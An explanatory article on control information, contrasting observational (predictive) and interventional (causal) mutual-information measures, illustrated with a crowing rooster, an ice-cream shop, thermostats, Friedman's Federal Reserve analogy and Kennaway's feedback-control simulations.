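# Control information: measuring whether an agent's outputs predict outcomes or cause them

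## What is control information, and why does it have two definitions?

Control information measures, in bits, how closely an agent's outputs are associated with later events outside the agent. A thermostat turns up the heating, and an hour later the room is warm. A rooster crows, and soon afterwards it is light. Someone who knew about the heating or the crow could better guess the state of the room or the sky, and control information is the size of that improvement.

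"Go together with" is vague, and there are two ways to make it exact. The observational definition measures how well the agent's outputs predict later events. The interventional definition measures how much later events change when someone takes the outputs out of the agent's control and sets them arbitrarily. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, distinguished how much learning one variable's value improves prediction of another from how much changing the first alters the second. They wrote the paper because researchers kept using one measure for both. The two measures can give different results. The thermostat does well on both, but the rooster does well only on prediction, and some outputs control an outcome while predicting it badly.

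### Agents, outputs and the world outside

An investigator first has to draw a boundary around the agent. An output, A, is anything the agent emits that could reach the world outside the boundary, such as a rooster's crow or a heater setting. An external state, E, is a variable outside the boundary whose later value is of interest, such as the brightness of the sky or the temperature of the room. The horizon, k, is the number of time steps between them, so Aₜ is the output at time t and Eₜ₊ₖ is the external state k steps later.

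These choices change the answer. A heater setting has almost nothing to do with the temperature one second later, a good deal to do with it after an hour, and very little after a week. If the boundary encloses the boiler along with the thermostat, the boiler's flame is no longer an external state. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, treat the boundary, the scale of observation and the horizon as parts of the experimental specification, which the experimenter has to supply and cannot infer from having called something an agent. "The control information of this thermostat" is therefore undefined until someone specifies E and k. "Agent" here means only the side of the boundary that the outputs come from, so a rooster or a thermostat qualifies as easily as a person.

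### Uncertainty in bits

Both definitions rest on mutual information, a quantity from the theory of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948. Lozano-Durán and Arranz (2022), in *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems*, use a coin to introduce the idea of information. Observing an event of probability p yields −log₂ p bits. Heads on a fair coin has probability one half and yields one bit, while heads on a coin that always lands heads yields zero bits because the outcome is certain. The logarithm makes the information from separate tosses add up, so a particular sequence of n fair tosses, which has probability 0.5ⁿ, yields n bits.

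Averaging over all the outcomes, each weighted by its probability, gives the entropy of a variable, which measures how uncertain it is:

H(E) = −Σ p(e) log₂ p(e)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a two-headed coin has 0. A coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.81 bits, so its outcome is still fairly uncertain.

Now suppose a friend looks at a fair coin and calls out the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten. Before the call a listener faces 1 bit of uncertainty. After the call the odds are nine to one, and a nine-to-one coin has an entropy of 0.47 bits. What remains on average once A is known is the conditional entropy, H(E | A), and the mutual information is the reduction:

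I(A; E) = H(E) − H(E | A)

In this example, that is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. A friend who called at random would give 0 bits, and one who was always right would give 1 bit.

Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable, so an output with only two values, crow or silence, can't carry more than one bit about anything, however far its consequences spread. LuValle and colleagues make this point about flipping one cell in a grid of interacting cells. Many cells may respond, but together they hold at most one bit about the flip. Mutual information is also symmetric. In this story the coin produced the call, but each carries 0.53 bits about the other, so the figure doesn't show which produced which.

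### The observational definition

To get the observational number, one lets the agent behave as it normally does, records each output together with the external state k steps later, and computes the mutual information between the two columns of the record:

I(Aₜ; Eₜ₊ₖ) = Σ p(a) p(e | a) log₂ [ p(e | a) / p(e) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of an output a and a later state e. The agent emits a with frequency p(a), e follows a with frequency p(e | a), and e occurs with overall frequency p(e). If knowing the output doesn't change the probability of e, the ratio in the brackets is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The sum equals the difference of entropies above.

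There is an obvious way for this number to come out too high. Many external states change slowly. A room that is warm now will probably be warm in ten minutes, and a thermostat's setting depends on how warm the room is now. Its outputs would predict the later temperature to some extent even with the heater unplugged, simply because they repeat news about the present. A common variant removes this by conditioning on the present external state:

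I(Aₜ; Eₜ₊ₖ | Eₜ) = H(Eₜ₊ₖ | Eₜ) − H(Eₜ₊ₖ | Eₜ, Aₜ)

This quantity is the information the output adds for somebody who already knows the external state. Transfer entropy, a close relative, conditions on a longer stretch of the external variable's past. This conditioning gives the measure a direction, from source to destination. Lizier and Prokopenko stress that transfer entropy still measures observed correlation, although a conditional one, so its direction should not be read as causation.

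### Common causes, and setting an output instead of watching it

In general, the variant can't remove the influence of a common cause (also called a confounder), a variable that acts on both the output and the external state. *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) gives a very simple example. A variable W takes the value 0 or 1 with equal chance, and two others, X and Y, each copy it. X and Y always agree, so their mutual information is 1 bit, the most that two binary variables can share. But neither affects the other. If someone held X at 0, Y would still copy W. The order of events doesn't show whether X affects Y either, since X may well copy W before Y does. *Directed Information* (2026), a review, uses the same causal structure to distinguish dependence from causal effect.

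Judea Pearl's work on causation gives "reaching in" an exact meaning. Pearl's theory describes a system as a set of mechanisms, one for each variable, that compute each variable from its direct causes plus some chance. An intervention, do(A = a), replaces the mechanism that normally produces A with the constant a and leaves all the other mechanisms unchanged. The distribution of E in the altered system is p(e | do(a)). The ordinary conditional probability p(e | a) comes from the occasions in the unaltered system when A happened to equal a, and whatever normally brings about a was probably present then too. With the two copiers, the probability that Y is 1 is 100% given that X is 1, but 50% given do(X = 1).

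Ay and Polani compare the method to tracing water. Hydrologists who want to know where a river goes pour in a dye that does not occur in the river and look for it downstream. Here, a randomly chosen output serves as the dye. Because nothing else in the system is correlated with the random choice, any information about it that shows up in E must have travelled there through A. They note that the comparison is limited because flows of information, unlike amounts of water, do not add up, so one can't inject a little noise and scale up the result.

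### The interventional definition

For the interventional number somebody has to choose how often to force each output. That choice is the intervention protocol, q. The experimenter draws an output from q without regard to anything going on in the system, forces it, waits k steps and records the external state. The number is the mutual information between the forced outputs and what followed them:

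I_q(Aₜ → Eₜ₊ₖ) = Σ q(a) p(e | do(a)) log₂ [ p(e | do(a)) / p_q(e) ]

where p_q(e) = Σ q(a) p(e | do(a)), summed over the outputs, is the overall frequency of e under the protocol.

The formula is the observational one with two replacements. The experimenter's protocol, q(a), replaces the agent's own habits, p(a), and what follows an output when someone imposes it, p(e | do(a)), replaces what follows when the agent emits it, p(e | a). If the output and the external state have no common cause, and nothing outside feeds back into the output, then p(e | a) and p(e | do(a)) are the same, and the two formulas give the same number when the protocol matches the agent's habits. For systems in which feedback is the only complication, *Directed Information* gives the size of the difference. The mutual information between the complete histories of X and Y splits into a part from X to Y and a part from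 Y back to X, and the average gap between observing X and setting it equals the part from Y back to X.

A less obvious difference is that a frequency p(e | a) exists only for outputs the agent actually emits. If a thermostat never goes above level 3, the record contains nothing about level 5. The heater's mechanism still determines what would happen at level 5, so p(e | do(a)) exists even there, which Ay and Polani note as a strength of the interventional condition. However, a record alone is often not enough to determine p(e | do(a)), which then requires an experiment or enough trustworthy knowledge of the mechanisms to replace one.

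Measuring control in bits can detect effects that don't change the average outcome. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024) point out in *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* that an intervention can reduce uncertainty about an outcome without changing its average. For example, a heater might have a steady setting that holds a room at 20 degrees and a faulty one that leaves it at either 15 or 25 degrees with equal chance. Both settings average 20 degrees, so the average effect of switching between them is zero. But you can always tell the setting from the temperature, so if a fair coin decides which setting to force, the interventional number is one bit. However, bits don't measure whether an effect is large in degrees or welcome.

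### The ice-cream shop

*Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2023) gives an example of how badly the observational number can mislead someone who wants to change an outcome. An ice-cream shop's daily sales are low, medium or high, scored 0, 1 or 2. Sales get one point if the day is warm and one point if the shop advertises. Half of all days are warm, and the shop advertises on one day in four, regardless of the weather. Few people wear shorts on cold days and some do on warm days, except that on one day in 64 the number is a category higher. The owner can't change the weather but could advertise more or get more people to wear shorts, and wants to know which would give more control over sales.

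Sales are low on three days in eight, medium on four and high on one, which gives an entropy of 1.41 bits. Suppose the owner counts the shorts outside. If there are few, the day is certainly cold, and if there are many, it is certainly warm. In both cases the only unknown is whether the shop advertised, which has three-to-one odds and an entropy of 0.81 bits. If there are some shorts, the day is almost certainly warm and 0.89 bits remain. The average remaining entropy is 0.85 bits, so the shorts carry 1.41 − 0.85 = 0.56 bits about sales (0.554 without intermediate rounding). If the owner looks at the advertising schedule instead, the weather is still equally likely to be warm or cold, so one bit remains and advertising carries only 0.41 bits about sales.

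Now suppose the owner intervenes by handing out shorts. Sales depend only on the weather and advertising, so handing out any number of shorts leaves the distribution of sales unchanged. Every ratio in the interventional formula is then 1, and the result is 0 bits under any protocol. In the model, only chance determines whether the shop advertises, so sales have the same distribution whether the owner imposes an advertisement or finds one already running. The result for advertising is therefore still 0.41 bits.

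| Variable | Bits about sales when the owner watches | Bits about sales when the owner sets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People in shorts | 0.56 | 0 |
| Advertising | 0.41 | 0.41 |

An owner who ranked the two by observation would pick the shorts. They score well in the left-hand column because they closely track the temperature, which carries about 0.6 bits of information about sales.

The figure of 0.41 in the right-hand column assumes a protocol that imposes advertising on one day in four, as the shop does anyway. If a fair coin decided instead, the interventional formula would give 0.5 bits. The measure that Simoes and colleagues use stays at 0.41 under every protocol, because they subtract from the entropy of sales in the undisturbed shop. The left-hand column also depends on frequencies, and this is a bigger problem because they can change the ranking. If the shop had been advertising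 on half of its days, advertising would carry 0.5 bits in the ordinary record and the shorts slightly less, so the observational ranking would be correct by a small margin. Advertising would work exactly as well as before, so the observational measure can make an effective action look weak just because the agent rarely takes it.

The owner could have caught the mistake without handing out any shorts by recording the temperature. Among days of equal temperature, the number of people in shorts doesn't predict sales. But this works because the owner knows what to record, and in some systems even a complete record of every variable would not be enough. Ay and Polani constructed two such systems, each with an output A and an external state E. Both variables are either 0 or 1 and start out opposite, with a fair coin flip determining which starts at 1. In the first system, each variable copies the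 other's last value at every step. In the second, each variable reverses its own last value, regardless of the other variable. Both systems produce the same record, in which A and E swap values forever.

At a horizon of one step, the plain observational number is 1 bit for both versions. The variant that conditions on the present external state is 0 for both, since the present E already determines the next one. The interventional number, with a fair coin as the protocol, is 1 bit for the copiers, where a forced A appears in E one step later, and 0 for the reversers, where it never does. So the plain number is right only for the copiers, and the conditioned number only for the reversers. No formula that uses only the record can be right for both, because it must give the two systems the same answer and their correct causal answers differ. This is the main reason to keep two definitions, since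 more data would not turn the observational number into the interventional one.

### The name and its relatives

"Control information" is not a standard name for either quantity, and most of the relevant literature uses other names. Ay and Polani call their interventional measure information flow, and Simoes and colleagues call theirs causal information gain. The best-known relative is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, defined as the information-theoretic capacity of an agent's actuation channel. This is roughly the most information the agent's actions could convey to its later situation under any probability distribution over those actions. Empowerment therefore measures potential influence. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) gives the example of a car, which has more empowerment with a full tank than with an empty one, whether or not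 anybody drives it. Effective information, which *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) builds on, instead makes every state of the source equally likely. Philosophers of science have a version too, called causal specificity. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity. Supplementary Online Materials*, found that it is not well defined without a probability distribution over the states of the cause.

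Corning used the term "control information" earlier, in *Control information* (2001) and *Control Information Theory* (2007). He used it to mean the know-how to control matter and energy in purposive processes, and proposed measuring it by the available energy it controls rather than in Shannon's bits.

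## How can a rooster's crow predict the sunrise without causing it?

A rooster's crow predicts the sunrise without causing it because the two have a common cause, the Earth's rotation. The rotation brings the sun over the horizon every morning. It also produces the daily cycle of light and dark, which sets the rooster's circadian clock (an internal clock with a period of about 24 hours), and that clock triggers the crow.

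A rooster's crow comes before the sunrise but doesn't cause it. The rooster crows while it is still dark because light on earlier days has set its internal clock to run ahead of the next dawn. Similarly, a commuter's alarm goes off before the train leaves because the timetable determines both times. The train would leave on time even if the alarm failed.

### A thousand days of crowing

Suppose the sun rises at the same time every day, so that a randomly chosen hour has a 1 in 24 chance of containing the sunrise. At the start of each hour a rooster either crows or stays silent. It crows in 90% of the hours in which the sun is about to rise and in 5% of the others. A thousand days, or 24,000 hours, would then look like this:

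| | Sun rises within the hour | Sun does not rise within the hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crow | 900 | 1,150 |
| Silence | 100 | 21,850 |

Before hearing anything, a listener who doesn't know the time has this much uncertainty about whether the sun will rise within the hour:

H(E) = −(1/24) log₂(1/24) − (23/24) log₂(23/24) = 0.250 bits

The figure is low because "no sunrise" is the right guess 23 times out of 24. After a crow, the probability of sunrise is 900 in 2,050, or 44%, which has an entropy of 0.989 bits. After silence it is 100 in 21,950, or just under half a percent, which has an entropy of 0.042 bits. The bird crows in 8.54% of all hours, so the average uncertainty that remains is

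H(E | A) = 0.0854 × 0.989 + 0.9146 × 0.042 = 0.123 bits

The observational control information is the difference, 0.250 − 0.123 = 0.127 bits. Listening to the rooster removes about half of the uncertainty.

Hearing a crow makes a listener less sure whether the sun is about to rise. Before the crow, the listener could be fairly sure it wasn't, but now the chances are close to even. Mutual information averages over both crowing and silence, and here the reduction in uncertainty comes from the silent hours, which are far more common.

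To get the interventional number, an experimenter would toss a coin each hour to decide whether the rooster crows. Nobody needs to run this experiment, because we already know that crowing doesn't affect the Earth's rotation. The sun would rise in 1 hour out of 24 whether the experimenter forced a crow or prevented one, so the interventional number is 0 bits under any protocol, as it was for the shorts outside the ice-cream shop.

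### Giving the listener a clock

The observational number also falls to zero if the listener knows the exact hour. Sunrise is certain in one hour of the day and impossible in the other 23, so no uncertainty remains for the crow to remove:

I(A; E | hour) = H(E | hour) − H(E | hour, A) = 0 − 0 = 0

This zero alone doesn't rule out control, because Ay and Polani's two copying variables also gave zero once the observer knew the present external state, even though each controlled the other. The rooster's zero is informative because the bird makes mistakes. On 100 mornings it stayed silent in the hour of sunrise, and the sun still rose. It crowed 1,150 times at other hours, and the sun never rose early. If the crow raised the sun, the sunrise should have been different in these cases.

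A perfect rooster, one that crowed before every sunrise and at no other time, would carry the full 0.250 bits of information about the sunrise. Knowing the hour would still reduce this to zero, but with no silent dawns or midnight crows, the record would be equally consistent with the crow causing the sunrise and merely predicting it. The better the rooster predicts, the less its record can show about what would happen if it didn't crow. Even an imperfect rooster's mistakes are good evidence only if whatever causes them doesn't also influence the sunrise, which is one of the conditions for adjusting for a common cause.

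Knowing only part of what the hour determines removes only part of the association between the crow and the sunrise. Suppose a listener can see whether it is dark, and it is dark for twelve hours of the day. In the daytime the crow adds no information, since the sun is already up. In the dark the chance of sunrise within the hour is 1 in 12, and a crow raises it to 62%. Averaged over day and night, the crow still carries 0.115 bits, barely less than before, so the variant that conditions on the present external state removes little of the association here. Transfer entropy, which conditions on a longer past, would do better if that past covered a whole day, because the time of yesterday's sunrise reveals the hour.

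### Writing "the rooster does not cause the sunrise" as an equation

A rooster's crow regularly accompanies the sunrise but doesn't cause it. Judea Pearl used this example in a 1996 lecture, *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect* (Pearl, 2009), to argue against the idea that causation is a habit of mind people form when they see one thing regularly accompany another. The philosopher David Hume had described people learning in this way that flame causes heat. Pearl remarks that Hume must have known that the rooster's crow accompanies the sunrise just as regularly.

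Pearl then asks what would change if the rooster did cause the sunrise. People could shorten the night by waking the rooster earlier. This leads Pearl to define Y as a cause of Z if manipulating Y can change Z.

In do-notation, the statement that the rooster has no such effect takes one line:

p(sunrise | do(crow)) = p(sunrise)

Pearl says in the Amstat News interview *Turing Award Winner, Longtime ASA Member Publishes The Book of Why* that readers doubt that statistics lacks the language for causal claims until he asks them to express "The rooster crow does not cause the sun to rise" in mathematics.

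The equation from the previous section, I(A; E | hour) = 0, uses only ordinary probability and is true of the rooster. But it doesn't mean that crowing has no effect on the sunrise, since an equation of the same form also holds for the two copying variables. The choice to condition on the hour also rests on a belief about what causes what. So Pearl's complaint seems right, although this equation is often good evidence for Pearl's equation.

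In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie place causal questions on a ladder of three rungs: seeing, doing and imagining. The first rung covers associations, and Wikipedia's article on the book illustrates it with the rooster and the sunrise. The observational number belongs on the first rung and the interventional number on the second. If the rooster crowed this morning, a third-rung question would be whether the sun would have risen if the rooster had kept quiet.

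A teaching story in STAAR, a review from St Anne's College, Oxford, describes a people who reason only on the first rung, association. They worship roosters and defend their faith with two thousand years of records, in which crowing and sunrise have a correlation of 0.99.

### Does the bird really use a clock?

The explanation so far assumes that an internal clock triggers the crow. A simpler explanation would be that roosters react to the first light or to each other. Because people also hear roosters at other times of day, *Circadian clock determines the timing of rooster crowing* (Shimmura and Yoshimura, 2013) investigated whether a clock controls the crowing.

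The researchers used an inbred laboratory strain. They kept several groups of four birds in a room for weeks at a time with a video camera running (Smithsonian Magazine, *How Do Roosters Know When to Crow?*). The birds had 12 hours of light and 12 hours of dim light each day for 14 days, and constant dim light for another 14 days (Lee, 2013, *How a Rooster Knows to Crow at Dawn*).

Under the first schedule, the roosters began to crow about two hours before the lights came on, too early to be reacting to them. *Cock-a-doodle-doo*, from the researchers' own Nagoya University, gives two to three hours. In constant dim light, the birds kept crowing once per cycle, although no dawn followed. Their cycle was now slightly shorter than a day, at 23.7 hours according to Nagoya University and 23.8 according to Lee. Canadian Poultry Magazine reports that they crowed 10 to 15 minutes earlier each day.

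This drift is the best evidence for the clock, because a hidden outside signal, such as street noise, would have kept the birds on a 24-hour cycle. At 12 minutes a day, the birds would be nearly three hours ahead of their original schedule after two weeks. After about four months they would have crowed at every hour of the day, and over that whole period the crow would carry no information about the sunrise outside. A farm rooster's crow keeps predicting the sunrise because daylight keeps correcting the bird's clock.

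The one-hour horizon in the worked example is also too short for real roosters. If a rooster starts crowing two hours before dawn, its first crow would predict sunrise poorly with a one-hour horizon but well with a three-hour one.

Shimmura and Yoshimura found that light and the crowing of other birds can also set off a crow. The clock affects these responses too, since they were stronger in the morning than at other times. The stray crows that make up the 5% in the worked example may therefore have their own causes, such as another rooster's crow.

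### The crow's effect on other roosters

The crow's control information is zero when the external state is the sun, but not when it is the bird in the next cage. Shimmura, Ohashi and Yoshimura (2015), in *The highest-ranking rooster has priority to announce the break of dawn*, studied three groups of four roosters. They let each group live together and recorded which birds pecked, chased and threatened which others, which gave a clear ranking from first to fourth. Then they moved the four birds into separate cages in a room sealed against outside light and sound, and recorded their crowing.

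The top-ranking bird crowed first on 97.6% of mornings. The others followed within a few tens of seconds, usually in order of rank. Their starting times varied from day to day with the top bird's, with a correlation of 0.98 for the second-ranking bird, 0.85 for the third and 0.78 for the fourth.

These correlations alone don't show that the top bird controls the rest. All four lived under the same lamps, so each bird's body clock could have triggered its crowing separately, much as the Earth's rotation produces both the crow and the sunrise. To check, the researchers kept the lights constantly dim, which removed the shared signal, and the birds in each group still crowed on the same cycle. Temperature loggers under the skin showed that the birds' body clocks were running at different speeds. If each bird had been following only its own clock, their crowing would have drifted apart, so the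 birds must have been responding to each other.

They also removed the top bird. The second-ranking bird then crowed first on 92.7% of mornings and the remaining two followed it. The group's crowing cycle became shorter in two groups and longer in the third.

The two percentages allow a rough interventional calculation. Suppose a fair coin decided each morning whether the top bird would be in the room. The second-ranking bird would crow first on at most 2.4% of mornings with the top bird there and on 92.7% without it. The coin would carry at least 0.73 bits of information, out of a possible 1, about whether the second-ranking bird crows first. This assumes that the birds react to one morning's absence as they did to a lasting one, and the data come from only twelve birds. The calculation also measures the effect of removing the whole bird, not just its crow.

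To isolate the effect of sound, Shimmura and colleagues played recordings of a familiar rooster through a loudspeaker at 100 decibels, one crow every ten seconds for three hours. The birds crowed in response, but their predawn crowing did not shift to match the time of the recordings. The researchers conclude that lower-ranking birds wait for the top bird without resetting their own clocks. An imposed crow can therefore change what another rooster does in the next minute while having no detectable effect on the timing of that rooster's clock. Even within one pair of birds, whether a crow has a causal effect depends on which external state is measured and over what horizon.

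Later work has come closer to forcing a live bird to crow. *Cholecystokinin induces crowing in chickens* reports that a receptor for cholecystokinin, a chemical messenger in the brain, is more active in birds that crow than in birds that don't. Putting a drug that acts on this receptor into the fluid-filled spaces of the brain made birds crow. An experimenter could use the drug to make birds crow at randomly chosen times, although it might change other behaviour too.

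The crow's purpose is probably to influence other birds. *Domestication effects on crowing in chickens*, a 2025 study, describes crowing as the main territorial announcement of the red junglefowl, the chicken's wild ancestor, and notes that how often a male crows is the main sign of his rank.

### Chantecler's silent morning

In Rostand's *Chantecler*, a verse play that opened in Paris in 1910, a rooster named Chantecler believes his crowing makes the sun rise. He has crowed before every dawn, and dawn has always come. When the sky is grey, he concludes that he sang badly. A blackbird overhears him and gives the correct explanation: "You feel the dawn coming, and then you crow!" But the blackbird assumes Chantecler already knows this and is only trying to impress a pheasant-hen.

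In the play, the Pheasant-hen tests whether Chantecler's crowing makes the sun rise. She first limits him to one crow a day for a month and points out that the sky is as red as ever. Her result is invalid because Chantecler has secretly been crowing more than once a day. Each night he waits until she is asleep, goes off to crow as often as he thinks necessary, and comes back to deliver the last crow beside her.

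Next she asks him for a full day of silence. He refuses, and when she suggests that the dawn might come without his help, he answers that he will not know it. So she tricks him by letting him listen to a nightingale until the night is nearly over. When a poacher shoots the nightingale, she comforts the rooster under her wing, which also hides the horizon. Then she steps back and shows him that day is breaking without his crow. Her trick is an ablation, the removal of an output to see what changes.

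Chantecler soon recovers and says that some power from yesterday's song must have been left in the air. He is proposing a longer horizon, which has some merit because one silent morning cannot rule out an effect that lasts two days. It also cannot rule out help from the other cocks in the valley, whom he had earlier credited with speeding up the dawn. Silencing all the cocks, including Chantecler, for a month would answer both objections.

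In his second reply, the rooster changes the external state he claims to control. Asked what night is left for him to drive away, he names "the night of the eyelid", meaning that he can still wake people up. This claim doesn't depend on the sun, and we could test it by having him crow at random hours outside a farmhouse. The Pheasant-hen, who has just shown him that the day can break without him, agrees that he will wake sleepers.

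## How can an output control an outcome and yet not predict it?

An output can control an outcome without predicting it when the agent uses the output to keep the outcome constant. For example, a good thermostat uses a heater to hold a room at 20 degrees in any weather. Knowing what the heater is doing doesn't help anyone guess the temperature, because the temperature is always the same. A rooster's crow is the opposite case, since it predicts sunrise but doesn't cause it.

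While a thermostat is warming up a cold room, its output does predict the temperature, because the room gets warmer after the heater comes on. The output stops predicting the temperature once the room reaches the target and the heater only has to cancel disturbances.

### A thermostat that never misses

Suppose the weather pushes a room one degree above or one degree below 20, with equal chance. Call this disturbance D, so D is +1 or −1. The thermostat senses it and runs the heater just far enough above or below its usual level to cancel it, which makes the output A = −D. The external state E is the room's final distance from 20 degrees:

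E = D + A = D − D = 0

E is always 0, so its entropy is 0 bits, and learning the heater setting can't reduce an uncertainty that is already zero. The observational control information is

I(A; E) = H(E) − H(E | A) = 0 − 0 = 0 bits

For the interventional number, an experimenter disconnects the thermostat and tosses a fair coin to set the heater to +1 or −1. The setting no longer depends on the weather, so four cases are equally likely:

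| Forced setting, A | Weather, D | Temperature, E |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | +1 | +2 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 |

The temperature is +2 in a quarter of cases, 0 in half of them and −2 in the remaining quarter, which gives an entropy of

H(E) = ¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits

Even when the forced setting is known, two temperatures are equally likely because the weather is still unknown. That leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so the interventional control information is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 bits. The setting can be inferred from the room's temperature only in the half of cases where the room is two degrees off. In the rest, the room is at 20 degrees, which either setting could have produced.

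If the experimenter also knows the weather, the number rises to 1 bit. On a day when D = +1, for example, the temperature is +2 or 0 with equal chance, and the setting determines which:

H(E | D) − H(E | D, do(A)) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

Knowing the weather doesn't help someone who only observes the thermostat. A working thermostat always turns the heater down when the weather is warm, so the record contains no warm day with the heater turned up. The ice-cream shop owner could correct a misleading number by comparing days of equal temperature, but comparing days with the same weather leaves the thermostat's observational number at 0, because the heater setting never varies among them.

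The heater's setting predicts the temperature better when the thermostat is less reliable. Suppose the sensor misreads the weather with probability e, and each misreading makes the heater double the disturbance instead of cancelling it. The observational number is then exactly e bits. It is 0.1 bits if one reading in ten is wrong. If half the readings are wrong, it is 0.5 bits, the same as in the experiment, because a useless sensor sets the heater at random, as the coin did.

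### Friedman's thermostat and Rowe's driver

The thermostat comparison comes from *The Fed's Thermostat* (Friedman, 2003). It likened US inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room without a thermostat in a very variable climate, and inflation since then to the temperature of the same room with a reasonably good thermostat. Friedman argued that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had learned to keep prices steady by adjusting the quantity of money.

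Friedman explained the task with an identity, MV = Py. M is the quantity of money, V is its velocity (how often a dollar changes hands), P is the price level and y is the quantity of goods and services the economy produces. If velocity rises while production stays the same, prices must rise unless the quantity of money falls. Velocity climbed to nearly 20% above its trend by 1997 and then dropped back. The Federal Reserve held money growth to 3.2% a year during the climb and raised it to 7.5% during the drop, and inflation stayed low and fairly stable throughout.

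In these years, money growth was the output, inflation was the external state and velocity was the main disturbance. Money growth more than doubled with little visible effect on inflation, so somebody who studied only this period might conclude that money doesn't affect prices. Friedman believed that it does, but the article doesn't discuss this mistake. The economist Nick Rowe discussed it in a blog post about "Milton Friedman's thermostat", and Durusau (2012) reprinted the central passage in *…Milton Friedman's thermostat*.

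Rowe imagines a passenger who knows nothing about cars, watching a skilled driver keep a constant speed on a hilly road. The pedal and the road both go up and down, but the speed never changes. The passenger could easily conclude that neither the pedal nor the hills affect the speed.

Rowe argues that including the hills in the analysis would not help, because the pedal follows the slope so exactly that no regression can separate their effects. A clumsier driver's speed would vary, but the variations come from the driver's misjudgements and can make the pedal's effect look reversed. For example, if a heater cancels only half of each disturbance, then A = −D/2 and E = D/2. On cold days the heater runs half a degree high and the room is half a degree too cold. The setting now predicts the temperature perfectly, so the observational number is a full bit, but in the record more heating goes with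 a colder room.

The blog post *monetary policy analysis is hard* (2017) applies Rowe's story to the Federal Reserve, with monetary policy as the pedal and inflation as the speed. It quotes economists who found that measured inflation expectations don't help forecast changes in inflation. They thought this was probably because the central bank had succeeded in stabilising expectations, so the finding wasn't evidence that expectations are unimportant.

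One objection is that this reasoning could excuse any failed theory. A passenger who believed that the car's radio controlled its speed could say that the driver was adjusting the volume perfectly. I think the objection is right that this reasoning alone can't prove control. An observational number of zero is compatible with complete control and with none, so the evidence that the pedal works has to come from somewhere else, such as an experiment or a period of worse regulation. Friedman had such a period in mind, since he blamed the unstable prices before the 1980s partly on the Federal Reserve's wide swings in money growth.

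### Causation without correlation

A thermostat that senses the weather directly and cancels it perfectly is an idealisation. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated more realistic controllers, which work by feedback. The simplest one senses only the variable it is trying to hold steady. In the thermostat's terms, it keeps changing the heater setting at a rate proportional to the temperature error:

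dA/dt = k(R − E), where E = A + D

R is the target, which Kennaway set to 0, and k determines how fast the controller reacts. It settled in about a hundredth of a second, while the disturbance drifted randomly over about a second. A run of 1,000 simulated seconds gave these correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Pair of variables | Does one act directly on the other? | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
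| Output and temperature | Yes | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and temperature | Yes | 0.043 |
| Disturbance and output | No | −0.999 |

Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero in a run of this length. By that standard, the temperature is correlated with neither the disturbance nor the output, though it has a direct causal link with both. The disturbance and the output are almost perfectly correlated, even though the disturbance affects the output only through the temperature.

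If the variables are normally distributed, a correlation r corresponds to −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits, so the output carries about three millionths of a bit about the temperature at the same moment. If someone disconnected the controller and drove the output with an independent random signal of the same size, the temperature would be the sum of two equally large, unrelated parts, and the output would carry 0.5 bits about it.

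Mutual information can detect relationships that correlation misses, and Kennaway uses a capacitor to show when it helps. The current through a capacitor is proportional to the rate at which the voltage across it changes, so the voltage completely determines the current, but over a long run their correlation is zero. If the voltage follows a regular wave, a plot of current against voltage traces an ellipse, and mutual information would detect the pattern. If the voltage varies irregularly and the samples are far enough apart, the plot is a shapeless cloud and the mutual information vanishes too. The relationship is then visible only in samples close enough together to show the path from one point to the next. The controller's output and temperature have the same mathematical relationship, since the temperature error sets the rate at which the output changes.

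Measuring the disturbance may not help much unless the measurement is very accurate. With a perfect measurement, an analyst could add the disturbance to the output and get exactly the temperature. But when Kennaway hid a tenth of the disturbance's variance, the correlation between this sum and the temperature fell from 1 to 0.13. The controller had kept the temperature so steady that the hidden part of the disturbance varied much more than the temperature did.

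### Is exact cancellation too rare to matter?

Many methods for inferring causes from a record rely on an assumption called faithfulness. They represent a system as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and any such diagram implies that certain variables are independent. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) defines a probability distribution as faithful to a diagram if it contains no other independences. Kennaway sums up the assumption as "no causation without correlation". If an arrow runs from the heater to the temperature, a faithful record has to show some dependence between them, but the perfect thermostat's record shows none.

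Defenders of faithfulness reply that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. Suppose a disturbance of size D changes the temperature by bD, a heater setting of A changes it by cA, and the thermostat responds with A = −gD. Then

E = bD − cgD = (b − cg)D

The dependence disappears only if g exactly equals b/c. If b, c and g each came independently from a continuous range of values, the probability of an exact match would be zero. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) cites proofs of this result for two broad classes of systems without feedback loops.

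The mathematics is correct, but a thermostat's response is not independent of the effects it has to cancel. An engineer chooses g to match b/c because a thermostat with any other value would work badly. Kennaway argues that evolution does the same for living things, such as mammals that hold their body temperature nearly constant. A feedback controller doesn't need g to match b/c, because it keeps changing its output until the error is gone, however strong the heater is. When Kennaway varied the parameters, the pattern of correlations stayed the same.

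Near-cancellation is a problem even without a regulator. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* notes that finite samples look unfaithful surprisingly often. In that case, collecting more data should eventually reveal a weak dependence. But if the system has a good regulator, more data mostly gives a more precise estimate of a dependence near zero, and whatever dependence remains reflects the regulator's errors, as with Rowe's clumsy driver. So I find Kennaway's answer convincing for any system that might contain a regulator, which includes most of biology and economics.

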